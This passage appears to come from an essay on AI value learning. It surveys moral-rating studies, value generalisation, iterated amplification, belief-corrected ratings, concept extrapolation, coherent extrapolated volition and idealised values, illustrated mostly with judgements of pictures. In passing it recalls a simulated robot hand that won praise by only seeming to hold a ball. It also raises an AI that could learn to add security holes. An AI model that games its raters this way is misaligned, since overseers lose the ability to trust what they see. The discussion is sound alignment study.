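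The size of a model's ratings also matters more in ethics than in judging pictures. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports an experiment in which two older models' ratings of 60 actions correlated highly with the average ratings of 940 people, but differed clearly from them on 52 of the actions. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better. Such differences would hardly affect a ranking of pictures, but they could easily change a decision about whether one serious wrong outweighs several small ones.

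A fairer test than any of these would compare a model's judgements with people's considered verdicts, like the test suggested earlier for beginners' ratings of paintings. The raters would get time, relevant facts and a chance to hear from those affected, instead of a year of study. The studies of advice collected only first reactions. Even a considered verdict is only as good as the arguments people hear before reaching it, and Hackenburg and colleagues' participants changed their views most when they heard the most claims, accurate or not.

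## How can human standards be extended to cases people cannot judge well?

De Font-Reaulx points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) that people will never react to most of the things they care about, however many verdicts they give. He would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but he never has, so nothing he has done reveals this. An AI would have to predict such values from the much smaller set of things he has reacted to. He calls this the *value generalisation problem*. It gets worse as AI becomes more capable, because a program that only picks the next song needs to predict far fewer values than one that could bring about things nobody has experienced.

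Statistics can sometimes extend human standards to cases people cannot judge well. Spotify can predict that a listener will like a band they have never heard, because many people with similar habits have heard it. But most human values depend heavily on context. Someone may love a gloomy landscape painting in a friend's study and dislike it in a hospital ward, and ratings collected on a website would not show the difference. Statistical predictions also depend on precedents, which the first cubist portrait did not have.

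De Font-Reaulx's own solution is to infer values from other values. Few people have met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but anyone can predict that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where *r*(*o*) is how much the person values *o* for itself, and each impact is the difference that *o* makes, by the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of some other outcome *x*<sub>*i*</sub>. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. The impact of being vaccinated is −5 − (−20) = 15. If she dislikes the needle by 2, she values vaccination at 13. If she learned that she was already immune, the value would drop to −2. An AI that recorded only her choice might conclude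 that she enjoys being vaccinated, and it would get the second case wrong.

This should help with many new moral questions, since a new drug or weapon mostly matters through its effects on things people already care about. It helps much less with pictures, because people usually value a beautiful picture for itself. Most of the picture's value is then in *r*(*o*), and the formula gives no way to find *r*(*o*) for something new. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as those of a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless.

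### Dividing a judgement into parts

One way to get better verdicts on hard cases is to give the judge more help. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues proposed *iterated amplification*, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, several copies of an AI answer those, and the person combines the answers. The AI then learns to give the combined answer by itself, and the person starts again with copies of the improved AI.

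At first the AI's answers are random, so the person has to work without its help. The AI soon learns to answer the questions that the person can answer unaided, which lets the person answer slightly harder ones, and so on. If all goes well, the final AI approximates an enormous team of copies of the person. Nobody ever supplies a correct answer, so the person's standards shape the AI only through their choices about what to ask it and how to combine its replies.

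Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial puzzles. In one, the AI had to work out where an item ends up after 64 items have been shuffled the same way up to 64 times. One can split this question by asking where the item is after half the shuffles, and then where the other half moves it from there. The AI learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split the questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a fixed program did the splitting, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split up real problems.

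Dale and Saad doubt that splitting up a problem would work in philosophy, where the parts of a problem depend on one another. People who work on the parts separately may distort the whole, and a larger team may just produce more false leads and more confusion over terms.

Beauty seems to have the same difficulty. A person judging a portrait could ask one copy about the colours and another about the drawing, but would also need to know whether the colours suit the drawing. With ten features, there are 45 pairs to ask about and 120 groups of three. The person would end up with many reports, and on Kant's view no number of reports amounts to a judgement of beauty.

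The method looks more useful for preparing a person to judge a work as a whole. One copy could check whether the light in a picture comes from a single direction, and another could find the earlier pictures that the painter was reacting against. The person could then look at the picture knowing both. Copies could also help with works too long to hold in mind, such as a 3,000-page novel.

However, a team of copies of one person has that person's tastes. The team has more time and attention, so it can catch things that one person would overlook. But if the person has a weakness for bright colours, every copy will have it too, and splitting the task further won't reveal it unless somebody thinks to ask about it.

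### Correcting for what the rater believed

A rater with good standards can also give a wrong rating because they misunderstand what they are looking at. People praised the simulated robot hand described earlier because they wrongly thought it was holding the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes that an AI should treat a rating as a judgement of what the rater believed had happened. The AI would then have correctly learned from the praise that people want the hand to hold the ball.

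They describe each result by a list of features. If *R*<sub>*i*</sub> is how much the rater values feature *i*, then

$$\text{rating} = \sum_i \varepsilon_i R_i, \qquad \text{true worth} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i$$

where ε<sub>*i*</sub> is how much of the feature the rater believes is there and λ<sub>*i*</sub> is how much really is. An AI that knows the ratings and the beliefs can often solve the first equation for the values, and then use them in the second.

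In a simplified version of one of their examples, with invented ratings, a rater scores three computer programs. Two of them contain a security hole, and the rater misses the one in program B.

| Program | What it really has | What the rater believes it has | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works, simple | Works, simple | 5 |
| B | Works, security hole | Works | 4 |
| C | Works, security hole | Works, security hole | −1 |

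The rating of B shows that the rater values a working program at 4, and the rating of A then shows that simplicity is worth 1. If the rater had seen only those two programs, the AI would have learned nothing about security holes. It could value a hole at −5, 0 or +5 without contradicting any rating, and at +5 it would start adding holes. Program C's rating of −1 is 5 less than the value of a working program, so the AI learns that a hole is worth −5. It can now correct program B's score from 4 to −1. An AI that treated every rating as correct would see two programs with the same features and scores of 4 and −1, and might average them to 1.5.

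The corrected AI overrules the rater by the rater's own standard, which de Font-Reaulx's smoker might also want. Lang and Forré prove that ratings determine the worth of every possible result if each result's features can be written as a weighted sum of what the rater believed about the examples. So the rater can miss a flaw many times if they notice it clearly in some other case, but a flaw that nobody ever notices doesn't affect the ratings.

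Their argument is mathematical, and its main weakness is that it requires knowing what the rater believed. If the rater had noticed the hole in program B and had good reason to think it harmless, the AI would be overruling a considered opinion. Lang and Forré show that a rougher model of the rater's beliefs can be enough, as long as it can represent everything the exact model can, and they suggest building one from the concepts inside large pretrained models. But a more flexible model leaves at least as much undecided as the exact one, so it may need more varied ratings.

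An AI also needs to model human mistakes that don't come from false beliefs. Someone may give a photograph of lightning over a cathedral a 9 because they think the photographer waited all night for it, then a 5 once they learn that the lightning came from another picture. An AI that modelled their beliefs could correct the 9, but it couldn't correct a high rating of a garish sunset by someone who sees exactly what is there and likes it.

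### Keeping more than one reading

People once defined death as the heart stopping. This worked well because everything else about death followed within minutes. The definition failed when surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and replace it with another. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a police AI that had learned the old definition and would arrest transplant surgeons. The paper calls this kind of failure *model splintering*, in which features that had always occurred together stop doing so, and a label that depended on them no longer fits. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

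Trained models can easily learn the wrong distinction from their examples and then fail on new cases. If every wolf in the training pictures stands on snow and every fox on grass, a model may learn only to tell white from green. One medical model seemed to detect collapsed lungs but had learned to detect the chest drains that doctors use to treat them.

The qualities people admire in a beautiful picture may now be separating. Until recently, making an intricately detailed picture nearly always took skill and patience, and people could admire the detail, the skill and the patience together. Image generators produce the detail without the patience. We can't tell from older ratings which of the three people were admiring, because the raters never had to choose between them.

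Stuart Armstrong, one of Franklin's co-authors, wants the AI to notice when this happens and keep several readings of the concept instead of settling on one. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he describes a test his company made from photographs of faces. The smiling faces had the word "happy" written on them and the others had "sad". A model trained on these could be sorting by expression or by text. It then receives unlabelled pictures in which smiling faces sometimes have "sad" written on them, and must find both readings.

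The unlabelled pictures matter because any set of examples fits a huge number of interpretations. If the training pictures all show a zero above a zero or a one above a one, people see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A computer could also use the upper left curve of either zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments. Given an unlabelled picture of a zero above a one, it can work out which features occur separately in practice and which interpretations are worth keeping. Armstrong reports that fairly standard training methods can do this for images. That is encouraging, though a word written across a face is much easier to separate from a smile than patience is from detail.

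After finding the readings, the AI can ask people which one they meant, which works if they know. But the raters who picked garish sunsets over better photographs would pick them again, so asking them would only confirm the mistake. A developer can still use the method to find where careful judgement is needed. Few of the pairs included a garish sunset, so the developer could send those to people willing to spend an hour on each.

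The AI can also act cautiously and try to do reasonably well on every reading. If its training rewarded it for videos of happy people, it might conclude that we want more happy people or that we want more videos of them. The second reading fits the training better, but Armstrong thinks the AI will be safer if it pursues both. He suggests adding the logarithms of their scores, so that doing very badly on one reading sharply lowers the total. An AI that chose art this way would tend to prefer mediocre pictures to ones that are excellent on one reading but poor on another. A picture that scores 5 on both of two readings beats one that scores 9 and 2, because adding logarithms ranks the pictures in the same order as multiplying the scores, and 25 is more than 18.

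Caution also fails when two readings are opposites. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, gave the example of someone who wants a large bank balance. They may always want one, or they may want a small one after a certain date, and after that date there is no good compromise between the two readings. Armstrong replied that an AI should ignore a reversal for which it has no evidence, and admitted that his way of combining readings is "more a placeholder than a full method". In art, however, such reversals can be real. If every rough picture in the training data was rough through carelessness, the roughness of a deliberately rough woodcut could make it bad on one reading and good on the other, and a slightly rough woodcut would satisfy neither.

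Some concepts seem to have extended well. Armstrong's favourite example is the sentence "all men are created equal". The men who wrote it did not mean to give women the vote, but later generations extended the idea to women's suffrage, and he regards this as a success. We agree with him partly because we hold the extended view ourselves.

### What people would want if they knew more

Hume's true judges are an early version of the more ambitious idea of replacing people's actual judgements with those of an idealised judge. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a simple case in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his decision without helping him. He would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was, and Yudkowsky calls this hypothetical choice Fred's *volition*.

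He then applies the idea to humanity as a whole. He proposes that a very powerful AI should act on the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. The third condition, being closer to the people they wish they were, can override a settled wish. If Fred wants to kill Steve and thinks he has good reasons, but would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded, killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

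Predicting any of this is obviously hard, and Yudkowsky names three things that should make the AI less willing to act on a prediction:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. Fred might end up wanting any of several things.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would want a banana if he didn't have one and reject it if he did.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now.

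All three should weaken a "yes" much faster than a "no". If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow, the AI shouldn't press cheesecake on people today, but it should perhaps stop anyone from destroying it. When the prediction is too chaotic, the AI should stop and ask. Yudkowsky also thinks people should not extrapolate someone else's volition beyond what that person would readily agree to, because people are too fond of interfering in each other's lives for their own good.

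This proposal rests on everyday cases like the diamond, not on experiments. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, calls it far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. Even phrases like "know more" seem to involve values, since someone has to decide which knowledge matters.

Where people's idealised wishes don't agree, the AI should leave the matter alone. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want the AI to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, but people may never agree about pizza toppings. They probably won't agree on many questions of taste either. If so, the proposal would protect people's chances to make and look at pictures but would not rank the pictures. This is a sensible policy for a powerful AI, but it doesn't help someone decide whether the cubist portrait is good.

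### Which route, and who chooses it?

Idealisation assumes that reflection leads to a particular set of judgements. A woman who spends a year studying abstract painting might learn to look for balance and colour, and then find them in Dutch still lifes when she studies those for a year. If she studied the still lifes first, she might learn to look for the texture of lemon peel and find the abstract paintings empty. She would see the same pictures in either order but could rank them differently.

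Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, thinks that values may depend on the route in the same way, and that choosing a route is itself a value judgement. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns most altruists who read it into egoists. An altruist who wants to know what she would value with full information has to decide whether reading it counts as learning or as a kind of brainwashing. Afterwards she would say that she had learned something, whether or not she had been brainwashed.

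She could choose the route by her present values, but she may be torn about those too, and if they are beyond criticism, she can't discover that she chose badly. She could choose the route her idealised self would choose, but she doesn't know which self that is until she has picked a route. She could require that the person who comes out at the end approve of the route, but many routes would pass that test, including some very bad ones.

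She may also reject the result. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny machines in patterns that the present Carlsmith can't understand. The present Carlsmith could have a world of happy puppies instead. The larger mind insists that this would be a terrible mistake, but Carlsmith sees no fact that obliges him to believe it. He concludes that people can treat their idealised selves as advisers but have to decide for themselves how far to trust them.

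This is a serious problem for anyone who wants idealisation to define the right answer, but it matters less for more modest uses. Carlsmith allows that hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks. A verdict that every reasonable way of idealising supports has some value, even if many other verdicts lack that support. The woman with two possible rankings might put the same crude paintings at the bottom of both.

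### Values that evolution would have given us anyway

Further reflection might also undermine values that nearly everyone holds, as in the evolutionary debunking arguments that Dale and Saad discuss. If you learned that your belief that baobab trees are native to Australia came from a pill designed to produce it, you would no longer have any reason to hold the belief, though it might still be true. Similarly, if natural selection would have made people want revenge whether or not revenge is ever right, the strength of that desire is poor evidence that revenge is right.

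Some of these arguments are against all moral values, while others are only against specific attitudes, such as revenge, selfishness or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. An AI that tried to work out what better-informed people would want would have to consider these arguments, because better-informed people would know about them. Those people might give up revenge, or decide that some people's prejudices should not count when the AI combines everyone's wishes.

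However, an AI that learned to accept good debunking arguments might also accept bad ones. If it concluded that people favour their own species out of tribal feeling, it might also reject their special concern for friends and family, which could have similar origins. Dale and Saad want AI to err on the side of changing its values too little, because a wrong response to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, whereas a correct response would not make a dangerous AI safe. People can also make a missed improvement later, if the AI lets them.

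Dale and Saad suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. Researchers could test it by giving the parliament invented evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad, and then asking it to vote on killing someone in return for a slightly larger budget. If the vote had to be unanimous, a single member could prevent the killing. The idea depends on the members making different mistakes. Dale and Saad's example uses three copies of GPT-4 with different training in philosophy, and an argument that fooled one copy might well fool the others. Doing nothing when the members disagree can also be dangerous, for instance when an AI is driving on a motorway.

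Natural selection has presumably shaped taste as well, including in faces. This influence matters less if beauty depends on how people respond. Dale and Saad point out that nobody bothers to debunk etiquette, because everyone accepts that our attitudes determine what is polite. A subjectivist can say the same about beauty, whereas a realist has to explain why natural selection would have made us able to recognise it.

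### Improvement or corruption?

When an AI's standard departs from people's judgements, people need some way to tell whether the standard has got better or worse. Arbital suggests that a change in moral belief is more likely to be an improvement if it comes from learning new facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. But each of these can go wrong. More arguments may just mean more claims, accurate or not, as in the debating experiment. Carlsmith's novel gives a reader more arguments to consider, but the reader may still regret reading it.

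It helps to know exactly what changed a rater's mind. If an AI marks down a program and points to a security hole, the rater can look at the hole and withdraw their earlier rating. This is much better evidence than the rater's agreement with a long, fluent essay about the program. With pictures, the AI can point out that the lightning in one comes from another photograph, but it may have nothing to point to when it only weighs colour differently from the rater.

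Researchers could also give the same facts and arguments to different groups in different orders, and put more trust in the changes of view that all the groups made. They could check whether the same method would have persuaded people of the opposite view just as easily. A method that can lead people to any conclusion gives no support to the one they reached. Carlsmith notes, though, that people come to love their home town in a similar way, since they would probably have loved another town if they had grown up there, and few of them regard that love as a mistake.

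Researchers could test this more directly by planting errors. They could take good ratings of photographs, raise the scores of all the sunsets, train an AI on the result and see whether its scores for sunsets came back down. They would also need a control in which the raters really did value sunsets more. A method that lowered the scores in both cases would be marking sunsets down whether or not the ratings were wrong.

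Testing can select for flaws the testers can't see, a weakness Wentworth also saw in trying several kinds of training data. Arbital gives a similar warning about trying a dozen definitions of idealised values. Suppose that one proposed standard in ten is sound, and that reviewers pass every sound standard and catch 80 per cent of the flawed ones. Of 100 proposals, 10 sound ones and 18 flawed ones will pass, so about 64 per cent of those that pass are flawed. A second, equally accurate group of reviewers would reduce this to about 26 per cent if its mistakes were unrelated to the first group's, but would not reduce it at all if it had the same blind spots.
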